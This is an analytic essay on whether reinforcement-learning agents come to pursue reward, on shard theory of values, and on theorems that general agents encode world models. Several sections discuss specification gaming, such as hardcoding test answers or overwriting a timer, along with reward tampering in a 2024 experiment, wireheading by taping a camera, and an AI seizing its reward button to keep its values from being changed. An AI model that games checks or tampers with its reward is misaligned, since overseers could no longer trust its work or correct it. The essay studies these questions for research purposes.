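Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. For a robot that earns reward by putting away trash, the test would be a choice between pressing its own reward button and clearing a room with the button disconnected. The 2022 argument that training will not normally produce such an agent has five premises:

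1. Reward acts on an agent by changing it. It makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations, and strengthens or creates the thinking that leads to them. Turner proposes reading "cognition-updater" wherever a text has "reward", to get rid of the suggestion of pleasure.
2. The thinking that leads to a rewarded action is usually about the task. The robot succeeds by recognizing trash and grasping it, so recognizing and grasping are what training strengthens.
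3. The most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to act for the sake of reward already, and have training strengthen that motive. Someone who bites into a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be is on this path. Someone who is thinking about friends and dinner is mostly not.
4. Early in training, an agent has no concept of reward and so has no such motive to strengthen. By the time it understands reward, it has acquired other goals.
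5. A capable agent with other goals will foresee that pressing the button would change what it wants. The robot would stop putting away trash, which is a bad outcome by its present goals, so it leaves the button alone.

Turner concluded that reward would be at most a secondary and weaker value in a capable agent, but acknowledges some evidence against this. People are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant sense, and some care a great deal about reward. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

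The fifth premise relies on the reasoning of the chess agent, which scores every future by its current reward function, so it presupposes an agent with something like an explicit utility function. The habit agent would leave the button alone only because it had never been rewarded for pressing it, and a single accidental press could start to change that. Turner's answer to accidental presses is to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

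### Three claims of different strength

In a follow-up of December 2025, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner separated three claims that the original essay had run together:

- Reward is not the agent's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize reward.

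The claim about definitions is the most secure, and the two-number policy is enough to prove it, but the claim was still worth making. In a retrospective on the forum version of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a slide at an alignment workshop. Turner says Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. A commenter suggested that they were talking past each other, because Bengio meant what the training process searches for and Turner meant what the trained policy pursues. Turner replied that Bengio had been making strong claims about the trained policies.

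The argument that reward functions do not represent goals is that a utility function gives the relative goodness of outcomes, while a reward gives the strength of an update. Trainers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, even though they don't want those steps for their own sake. The 2022 text went further and concluded that reward was "not an optimization target at all". The version now on the TurnTrout website claims only that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values. This is easier to defend, because training does push J(θ), an average of rewards, upward.

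The claim about what trained agents will optimize is a prediction, and most of the objections concern it.

### Convergence and selection

One reason to expect reward optimizers is that certain algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the most reward. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table of how good every situation is, and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. A huge reward anywhere in the table eventually leads the agent there from everywhere else. Turner points out that if this applied to people, a learning algorithm could make anyone cross the world for cocaine. But the proofs assume that learning covers every situation and action, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that real agents will learn the policy with the most reward. This is less reassuring for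 software agents, which can fail millions of times in simulated tasks without being harmed.

A more common argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must select agents that want reward. Researchers also select between training algorithms, keeping those that obtain the most reward across many tasks. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for one property selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting red objects. Selecting between algorithms does not change this, because comparing rewards does not reveal agents' motives either.

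This reply depends on the motives earning equal reward. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they don't. In the model, an agent attempts each task using either reasoning about how to get reward or a "local" skill specific to that task. Practice improves whichever one the agent used, and both the habit of reasoning about reward and skill at it partly carry over to other tasks. With a single task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant only if it starts out more effective or improves much faster. With more tasks, it gains from practice on all of them, while each local skill gains mostly from practice on its own task. If reasoning about reward is more effective on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, it becomes dominant given enough different tasks, even if it was very rare at first.

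Turner anticipated part of this in 2022, noting that a broad curriculum could reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, while each task strengthened its own skills only narrowly. The model makes the idea precise but does not show that real training behaves this way. It assumes, for instance, that getting better at doing a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. The model also covers every kind of reward-seeking, including by agents that want reward only as a means to something else and so may not be reward optimizers in Turner's sense.

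### A learned algorithm that pursues reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods. Turner suggests in a footnote that whether an agent optimizes reward probably depends on how much of its computation is search when it chooses an action. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for maximum reward over all computable models of its environment, would optimize reward. Turner does not expect this of a system that searches ahead but uses a trained network to judge the positions it reaches.

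The essayist Gwern Branwen objects that the claim can fail even when restricted to model-free methods, since such a method can train a network that runs a quite different algorithm inside. In Branwen's example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so forever if the reward moves to the right lever after training. Branwen then considers a network with memory that can see its past rewards, trained the same way except that the reward often switches levers. If the reward moves again after this network's weights are frozen, the network fails a few times and then switches levers. In Branwen's view, the policy gradient has produced an inner learner that models its environment and works to get reward.

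A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about similar experiments, calls such results basic theory. When present observations don't reveal the best action, any good policy has to depend on past observations, so it is unsurprising that a trained network explores first and then sticks with the lever that gives the most reward.

The frozen network responds to reward, which the two-number policy cannot do, so calling the training method "model-free" reveals little about the policy it produces. But switching levers is weak evidence of a goal. A rule such as "stay until the lever has failed five times, then switch" would behave in much the same way without predicting or ranking any outcome, and Branwen agrees that something this simple could replace the network. Turner's test can't be applied to this example, because it requires offering reward and the task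 separately, and here getting reward is the whole task.

### Models that know about reward beforehand

The most damaging objection is that language models do not fit the premise that an agent has no concept of reward early in training. Developers first train these models to predict enormous amounts of text and only later apply reinforcement learning. By then, the models have been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat.

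In 2022, Turner argued that reward-seeking cannot become an agent's primary motivation, because it would have to arise early, before the agent knows about reward. He compared worrying about early thoughts of reward to worrying that a robot putting trash away in a blue room will think "putting this away will make the wall blue" and learn to love blue walls. The essay said he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. In 2025, Turner withdrew the argument. If a model already has thoughts about reward, training can reinforce them like any others.

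Turner has two further reasons for considering reward optimization more likely now than in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act out that stereotype once they identify themselves as such. It also looks easy to train a reward optimizer on purpose. A developer could tell a model to maximize its reward while it generates answers, then train it on those answers with the instruction removed.

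Without the withdrawn premise, the rest of the argument predicts that training will strengthen whichever motives a model already has. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026) works this out for a model with several competing motives. The preference for each motive changes by that motive's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model acts from a wish to help the user 20 percent of the time and from a wish for high reward 10 percent of the time, and completes the task in both cases. The other 70 percent of the time, it fails and gets no reward. The average reward is 0.3, so one step at learning rate 1 raises the preference for helping by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the preference for reward by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The odds between them rise from 2 to about 2.15 in favour of helping, even though both earned the same reward.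 Continued training widens the gap until the wish to help dominates, but the wish for reward would dominate instead if it had started ahead.

Throughout such a run, the model appears to behave the same way on the training tasks whichever motive is strongest. The difference appears only in new situations where the motives would lead to different actions.

A motive's head start does not last if the other motive earns more reward. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly and can cheat on all of them. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it shifts to cheating. Geodesic presents these toy models as aids to intuition, not as proof about language models. If they are roughly right, whether reward becomes the goal depends on two things that the 2022 essay hardly discussed: the motives a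 model has when reinforcement learning begins, and how often its training tasks give more reward to an agent that thinks about reward.

### Specification gaming

By 2025, language models were gaming their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner answered that "reward hacking", as Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, covers two different behaviours. In *reward optimization*, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the maximum. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce highly rewarded work. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead hardcode the answers that the tests check for. Turner holds that basically all the observed cases are specification gaming, which the essay did not rule out.

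Some cases are hard to classify under this distinction. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model overwrites the timer so that it always reports zero. The timer supplies the input to the reward, as the camera does in the lamp example. The picture agent would tape over that camera because it values an image of a lit lamp, even if it had no concept of reward. If the camera also determines its reward, the agent would pass Turner's behavioural test for a reward optimizer, because it would choose a taped camera with reward over a lit lamp without reward. To find out what the agent values, an experimenter would have to disconnect the reward from the camera and see whether the agent still tapes over it.

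If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning, that doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. Turner lists four explanations. The model may use "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, repeat phrasing it picked up from text about AI, want reward as a means to something else, or want it for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued only against the last of these.

### The tampering experiment and the test Turner proposed

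Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's account, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken. Turner sees this as the result the essay predicted.

The result is evidence against the idea that the model wanted reward above all and saw how to get it. But we don't know why the model held back from editing its reward function, which weakens that evidence. It may not have cared about reward, but it may also have failed to think of the edit, or have learned from other training that tampering is wrong. The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent chooses its answers for the reward they bring without tampering with the reward mechanism. Turner acknowledges that nobody had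 experimental data on that kind of reward optimization. Researchers began trying to measure it in 2026.

Turner also published criteria for deciding that the prediction has failed. A paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Offered a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, in more than 70 percent of cases across varied tasks.
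- It learned this from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find unintended solutions.

A second prediction concerns the cause of the behaviour. Refuting it also requires evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about misbehaving AI. The same result in a model trained without any text about AI would be enough.

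Unlike most forecasts in this debate, these are specific enough to be proven wrong. But because a counterexample must influence the reward signal, a system that always prefers reward to the task but pursues it only through its answers would not refute the prediction, even though it would be a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition. Tampering also does not prove a desire for reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in it that an AI might seize its reward button to stop anyone from changing its values, and an agent that wants clean rooms could do so for that reason.

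### If the goal is not reward

An agent can have goals even if reward is not one of them. Standard theory uses the same number to update the agent and to define what it pursues. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates these two roles. On its account of human and animal minds, a reward signal is evidence about "basic value", roughly as light on the retina is evidence about distance. The mind represents basic value and tries to obtain it. Such an agent has no reason to wirehead, because manufacturing a reward would be like setting up an optical illusion for itself. It can still learn the wrong thing from a biased signal. For example, if healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, the agent's estimates of value will not converge on the right answer.

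Even if all three of Turner's claims are true, they rule out only an agent whose utility function is its reward. A trained agent could still have an explicit utility function over something else, none at all, or something in between, such as the many situation-dependent motives that Turner and others describe in *shard theory*.

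## Values as contextual influences on decisions

Shard theory is an account of how people come to have values, set out by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in a September 2022 essay. They define a value as "a contextual influence on decision-making" and call each influence a *shard*. For example, someone who values doing well at school has shards that favour studying and asking questions in many situations but may have no effect while they are on a beach holiday.

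*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship shard" that makes the person more likely to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

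The 2022 essay is about people. Turner expects something similar in artificial networks, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- Most circuits in the cortex start out close to random, and learning shapes them.
- The brain learns to predict its own sensory input, which gives it a world model.
- The brain also learns by reinforcement. Circuits that the genome does specify respond to events such as sugar on the tongue, and strengthen the thinking that led to them.

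David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, puts this in machine learning terms. The neocortex is roughly the trained network, and older structures beneath it supply the reinforcement. One can then ask which values a person would learn from different experiences or with different reward circuits.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that likes juice. At first the baby waves its arms and happens to bring a pouch of juice to its mouth. Sugar reaches its tongue, and the reward circuits strengthen whatever its brain was doing just before. After some repetition, the baby grabs any pouch it sees in front of it. The juice shard is now a reflex, much like the habit agent's lever-pulling.

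Meanwhile, the baby's world model improves until it can represent a pouch that is out of sight. If the thought of a pouch behind its back leads the baby to turn around and grab it, the baby gets juice, and reinforcement strengthens the link between that thought and the action too. A belief about juice can now activate the shard even when the baby can't see any.

Later still, the child can imagine what would happen if it walked to the kitchen. Plans that it predicted would lead to juice have often ended in sugar, so it becomes more inclined to adopt such plans. Pope and Turner describe this as the shard *bidding* for a plan. An active juice shard affects planning in whatever ways have led to juice before, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind at a useful moment. Other shards bid at the same time. A child who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets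 neither, so reinforcement also favours planning that settles on one course of action. The child doesn't need to think about reward at any stage, which fits Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal.

Neuroscientists have described a simpler kind of bidding in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain each control one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. A structure called the striatum lets only the strongest signal through.

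An adult's shard might consist of thousands of small rules. Turner imagines three from a candy shard: grab candy in the centre of view; when hungry and low on sugar, make getting candy a subgoal if a plan could achieve it; and salivate on hearing the word "candy" when slightly hungry. Someone who lost the salivation rule would still value candy. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, they would eat flowers when hungry.

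### What a shard does not rank

Pope and Turner do not commit to a formula for combining bids. In a simple version, the agent in situation c chooses the plan p with the highest total

Σ wᵢ(c) × bᵢ(p), summed over all shards i,

where wᵢ(c) is how strongly the situation activates shard i, and bᵢ(p) is that shard's bid for the plan. An agent with an explicit utility function uses the same ranking of outcomes in every situation. Here the weights change with the situation, so the ranking can change too.

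A shard doesn't have to rank every outcome; a juice shard, for example, doesn't influence a choice between two books. Some shards, such as the rule that makes the mouth water, don't rank any outcomes. Turner therefore calls the phrase "maximize my candy-value" a type error, which in programming means applying an operation to the wrong kind of object. A person who values candy may have no internal quantity that is maximized by having lots of candy.

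Even the formula above may oversimplify how people decide, because it puts all bids on a common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue from behavioural science that people have no such scale. They think people can compare options only by particular "covering values", which may reflect a person's goals, motivations or current state. They connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of merging several rankings of three or more options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

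For example, suppose one influence ranks tea over juice over water, a second ranks juice over water over tea, and a third ranks water over tea over juice. Two of the three favour tea over juice, two favour juice over water, and two favour water over tea, so majority voting produces a cyclic ranking. An artificial network can avoid this within a single decision because all its influences change the same numbers, the logits of its possible actions. But the relative sizes of those influences may differ in the next situation.

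### Caring about the world without a utility function

Like a model-based utility function, a mature shard can refer to things in the world model. The child goes to the kitchen because it believes there is juice there, and a photograph of juice would not satisfy it. Hibbard's concern for his dogs while they are out of sight could work the same way. An agent can therefore care about the state of the world without having a utility function over it.

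Pope and Turner expect most shards to attach to concepts in the world model and some to sensations. A plausible reason is that the image of a juice pouch changes with the angle and the light while the concept of juice stays the same, so a shard attached to the concept will work in more situations. But if two concepts always occur together in training, as the lit lamp and the camera image do, a shard may attach to either or both.

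Turner thinks that this kind of caring is safer than maximizing an evaluation. A mother who wants her child to work hard at school could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A very clever child who cares about her evaluation would look for plans that fool her. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to fool her, and has a reason not to fool itself, since that would lead to less work. Turner argues that an AI that values diamonds will similarly avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it about how many diamonds a plan will produce.

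Turner's rough pseudocode for such an AI makes the contrast less clear. The program starts with a plan to do nothing. It samples five changes to the plan, predicts their consequences, and adopts a change if a "diamond shard" gives the predicted result a higher score. The shard therefore scores predicted outcomes, as an explicit evaluator would. The program differs from a maximizer mainly in that it accepts local improvements instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan. A more capable planner would consider more plans and so find more that the shard scores wrongly. Turner replies that an agent that already values diamonds would choose not to search in ways that would mislead it, but this requires the agent to predict its own mistakes well.

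### Two shards in the lamp room

The five tests for explicit utility give different results for a reflex, a shard that can plan, and the agent as a whole.

| | DISTINCT | PREDICTIVE | CAUSAL | GENERAL | INDEPENDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex shard | No | No | No ranking to edit | No | No |
| Planning shard | Possibly | Yes | When active | No | Mostly |
| Whole agent | No single ranking | For some decisions | One shard at a time | No | No |

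The planning shard mostly passes INDEPENDENT, because a child who learns that the juice has moved still wants juice. The agent as a whole fails it, because a change in belief can also change which shards are active. A child who realizes that a room is a classroom may then rank shouting lower.

Suppose an agent in the room with the lamp has two shards. Its lamp shard bids for each action in proportion to the probability that the lamp will be lit. Its picture shard bids in proportion to the probability that the camera image will show a lit lamp. As in the earlier test, the lever does not work and the new switch works 80 percent of the time. The tape leaves the lamp dark, and the agent can take only one action.

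Suppose the switch gets a bid of 0.8 from each shard, while the tape gets 0 from the lamp shard and 1 from the picture shard. Suppose also that looking at the lamp mainly activates the lamp shard, and looking at a monitor showing the camera feed mainly activates the picture shard.

| The agent is looking at | Lamp shard's weight | Picture shard's weight | Total for switch | Total for tape | Choice |
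|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Presses the switch |
| The monitor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | Tapes the camera |

The agent has the same beliefs and options in both cases but makes different choices. With these bids, it uses the tape whenever the picture shard is more than four times as strong as the lamp shard. An agent with an explicit utility function could also value both the lamp and the picture, but their relative importance would not depend on where the agent was looking.

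An edit that reversed the lamp shard's bids would also have different effects in the two situations. At the lamp, the total for the switch would fall to −0.4, and the agent would use the tape instead. At the monitor, it would still use the tape. An experimenter who tried the edit only at the monitor might wrongly conclude that the agent did not value the lamp.

### Genes and arguments

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory treats the human mind too much as a blank slate. He cited evidence on *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Heritability averaged 49 percent across 17,804 human traits in a 2015 analysis of twin studies. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and growing up in the same family typically has little effect. Miller also argued that heritability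 should fall with age if genes only set up a few simple reward circuits before birth, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

Pope replied that the theory does not assume that everyone has the same reward circuits, or that these circuits stop working after birth. An artificial agent trained by reinforcement also acts randomly at first, and its behavior reflects its reward function more as training continues. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in people's values.

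In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes argues more fully that the two ideas are compatible. Parents can't reward a child's thoughts directly. They may praise good behaviour a few times a day, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. But a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might experience that reward 3,000 times a day, each time at the exact moment of the thought. Adults try out different places, jobs and friends, and settle into whatever suits their own reward circuits. If those circuits are heritable, the resulting personalities will be too.

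This answers the statistical objection, because heritability doesn't show whether genes affect a value through learning or by some more direct route, but the disagreement about mechanism remains. Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't wire up a fear of death directly, because it can't identify in advance which neurons will come to represent death. Miller answered that, by the same reasoning, genes couldn't build a spine. Pope responded that the difficulty is specific to connecting innate circuits with learned concepts. But a version of it applies to reward circuits too. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what kind of innate reward could make defiant thoughts rewarding, although he expects there is an answer.

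*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (Bose, 2024) finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits with conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a person who has eaten pork all their life may stop everywhere at once after a religious conversion, without a history of reinforcement in each setting. A defender of shard theory can reply that other shards, such as a wish to live by one's beliefs, influence what the person thinks about and plans. That is possible, but then general reasoning plays a large part in determining how far a value extends.

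### What would count against it

Shard theory rules out few sets of values. Different reinforcement histories can produce very different people, so almost any behaviour is compatible with some history. The theory also doesn't define a shard precisely enough for a researcher to identify one in a brain or a network. When asked how an experiment could refute the theory, its defenders pointed mainly to its assumptions. For instance, the theory would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement.

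Turner does derive some predictions from the theory. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner thinks they obeyed because the situation resembled earlier ones in which deference had been rewarded. Nobody has such a history with small dogs, so it would be evidence against the theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. The theory does rule out some behavior, then, but older theories of conditioning would predict the same thing.

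A more demanding test would be to predict, from a record of someone's rewards, what will influence their decisions and in which situations. Nobody has such a record for a person, but researchers who train an artificial network can record its rewards and vary them. Turner later ran experiments of this kind on a maze-solving network.

### One utility function with an extra input

An agent's values could also be described as a single utility function that depends on context, instead of as many shards. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* (2026) replaces the usual function U(s), which assigns a value to each state s of the world, with U(s, c), where c is the context. If the context makes no difference, this is an ordinary utility function. The essay credits shard theory as an influence and calls agents with a fixed U(s) "monomaniacal", even if they value many different things.

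The redescription is always possible, for the same reason that every policy maximizes some utility function. If c can include everything the agent has observed, U(s, c) can fit any behaviour. The essay notes that a policy rewritten to compute a utility function and then act on it need not reflect how the agent works.

Treating the shards as one function also hides where the influences came from and how a researcher might change them. The table for the two-shard agent could be written as a single U(s, c), but an experimenter could not learn from that formula that the agent has a separate lamp shard, or that the shard's rewards in training explain when it is active.

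The formula U(s, c) is also incomplete as a guide to planning because it does not specify which context the agent should use to evaluate a future state. Suppose the two-shard agent is looking at the lamp and foresees that it will soon walk to the monitor and use the tape. With its present weights, using the switch scores 1.2 and using the tape scores 0.5, so it has reason to hide the tape now. With the weights it will have at the monitor, the tape scores 1 and the switch scores 0.88, so it has no such reason. A simpler shard agent might not consider its later choices at all. This matters for claims that an agent will protect its goals, because an agent that merely has different values at different times may have no reason to stop them from changing.

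### From brains to networks

Miller's objection has little force against the claim about artificial networks, because engineers do start many networks from random weights and train them with a reward. But some of the support for the claim about humans doesn't apply to networks either. People keep learning throughout their lives, while a network's weights are often frozen before use. People also have changing bodily needs such as hunger, which give them an obvious reason to value juice more at some times than at others.

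Reinforcement itself may work differently in the brain than under the policy gradient. Byrnes thinks the brain favours whichever thought is most rewarding at the moment, whether or not it includes a plan. He says that to predict whether Carol will take cocaine, one should ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her, rather than whether she expects it to bring future reward. The policy gradient usually assigns credit to actions, and has no corresponding step that rewards a thought as it occurs.

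*AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues, without relying on facts about brains, that artificial neural networks start with a strong bias towards contextual values. Their initial weights are random, and far more utility functions depend on context than ignore it. For example, suppose there are three possible states, each either good or bad. An ordinary utility function can then take 2³ = 8 forms. With two contexts, there are 2⁶ = 64 forms, and only 8 of them ignore the context. This fraction shrinks rapidly as the number of contexts grows.

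Counting possibilities is weak evidence about a trained network, because training does not select among them at random. Nearly all possible images are noise, yet a network trained on photographs learns to produce recognizable pictures. The essay also argues that good performance in training does not constrain what an agent values in situations that training did not include. That is a good reason not to assume its values will stay the same, but it does not show that they will change. Whether they do depends on how the network generalizes, and training on many varied tasks might favour influences that work together towards one goal.

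## Does general competence require a world model and a single goal

One can ask what an agent needs to do well at many tasks in many settings, instead of counting the utility functions it could have. If broad competence required both a world model and a single goal, every sufficiently capable agent would have both, whatever its training. A theorem from 2025 comes close to proving that broad competence requires a world model. The argument that it also requires a single goal is informal, and several of its steps are doubtful.

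### A theorem about agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. P stands for any one of these *transition probabilities*, such as the chance that pulling the lever in a dark room leads to a lit room. Someone who knew all of them could predict the effects of any plan, so Richens and colleagues count a good approximation of them as a world model.

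The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and may allow alternative sequences. A goal's *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent achieves it at least 40 percent of the time.

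Suppose an agent keeps to failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n. The theorem says that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time (P = 0.5), this gives the following limits:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
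| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent in the last row may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its policy still contains a fairly accurate model because it maintains that rate on very long tasks. The limit is looser in relative terms for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent can be competent without having learned that it happens.

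These estimates describe the environment itself, whereas the beliefs derived from Savage's theorem may be false. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds, not that its preferences are consistent.

### Reading probabilities from either-or choices

The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can meet in two incompatible ways. Suppose the lever lights the lamp with probability 0.8, and the lamp goes dark again after each pull. An experimenter asks the agent to do one of two things:

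- press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the lamp light at most k times; or
- press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the lamp light more than k times.

The agent can't affect how often the lever works, so the only choice that matters is the button, which amounts to a bet on how often the lever will work.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best button |
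|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Red |

The best possible agent switches from blue to red at k = 8. Dividing 8 by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.8, which is exactly right in this case. The experimenter only needs to know which button the agent would press for each k, and never has to let it pull the lever.

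An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of k. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore press blue at k = 8, where the chances are 0.38 and 0.62, but not at k = 9, so it switches at 8 or 9 and the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9. More pulls give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal. A goal with ten pulls has a depth of 21, counting one sub-goal for the button and two for each pull.

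Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields all the transition probabilities. The agent needs to be competent only at these either-or goals, although the theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model in this sense. To light the lamp at the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to light it. It would choose the lever whether the lever worked 80 percent of the time and the alternative 10 percent, or the lever 30 percent and the alternative 20 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals doesn't narrow down the value of any single transition probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

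Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to tolerate uneven competence. But these agents were built with an explicit world model and a planner. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to exist, but it does not test whether a network trained end to end would acquire one.

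### Agents that are competent only in parts

No realistic agent stays within one failure rate on goals of every depth. If each repetition of a step cuts an agent's chance of success by 1 percent, then after 100 repetitions it has only 37 percent of the best possible chance. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for a broad class of suboptimal policies and any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. We can therefore learn little about what an agent knows from a guarantee that depends on the goal it does worst on.

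Their refinement considers one transition at a time. It uses goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability, as the bets on the lever do. If the agent keeps to a failure rate δ below 0.5 on such goals, its policy determines an estimate of that one probability with an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ × P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In an experiment with goals of depth 100, this limit was about 0.007, compared with 0.053 under the original theorem. The improvement holds for low failure rates and moderate depths. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the original limit can be stricter for very deep goals.

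The result fits how real agents learn. An agent may know exactly how a door it uses every day behaves and have false beliefs about a room it never enters. In a 625-square maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where their method had certified the agent's knowledge, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified spots, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, had an explicit model and planner. Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, for comparison.

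When an agent performs badly, its behaviour reveals much less about its world model. Lu and colleagues prove that one can then construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees the agent circling in the maze can't tell whether it is wrong about the walls or plans badly with correct beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar problem for inferring goals.

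Both theorems assume that the agent sees the complete state of the world, but wireheading is a problem only because agents don't. An agent that saw the lamp directly would have no camera to tamper with. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav extend the result to agents with partial observations. They assume that the agent is optimal on a rich class of goals and that an experimenter can restart its situation to recreate a history, at least approximately. Such an agent must encode a model that predicts its observations, which in the lamp room means predicting what the camera will show. A network may well represent the lamp itself to make these predictions, but the theorem guarantees only the predictions, and Hibbard's utility function requires a representation of the lamp.

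### What "contains a world model" does not mean

In all of these results, the goal comes from outside, as an input to the policy. Richens and colleagues present their method as a complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. None of the three methods derives both a world model and a goal from the policy alone.

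An experimenter can't offer the red and blue buttons to an agent that tries only to light the lamp, because that agent does not accept other goals. The theorem applies more naturally to a system that follows instructions. It implies that a system that follows a wide range of long instructions well must know a great deal about its surroundings. It does not establish what the system would pursue without instructions, or whether the system follows them to achieve some further goal.

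The phrase "contains a world model" also overstates the theorem, which shows that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores them in a separate part. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, and a table lists the next turn for every combination of current junction and destination. Someone could work out the city's road map from the table's 999,000 entries, but no part of the table is a map, and looking up a turn doesn't involve consulting one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

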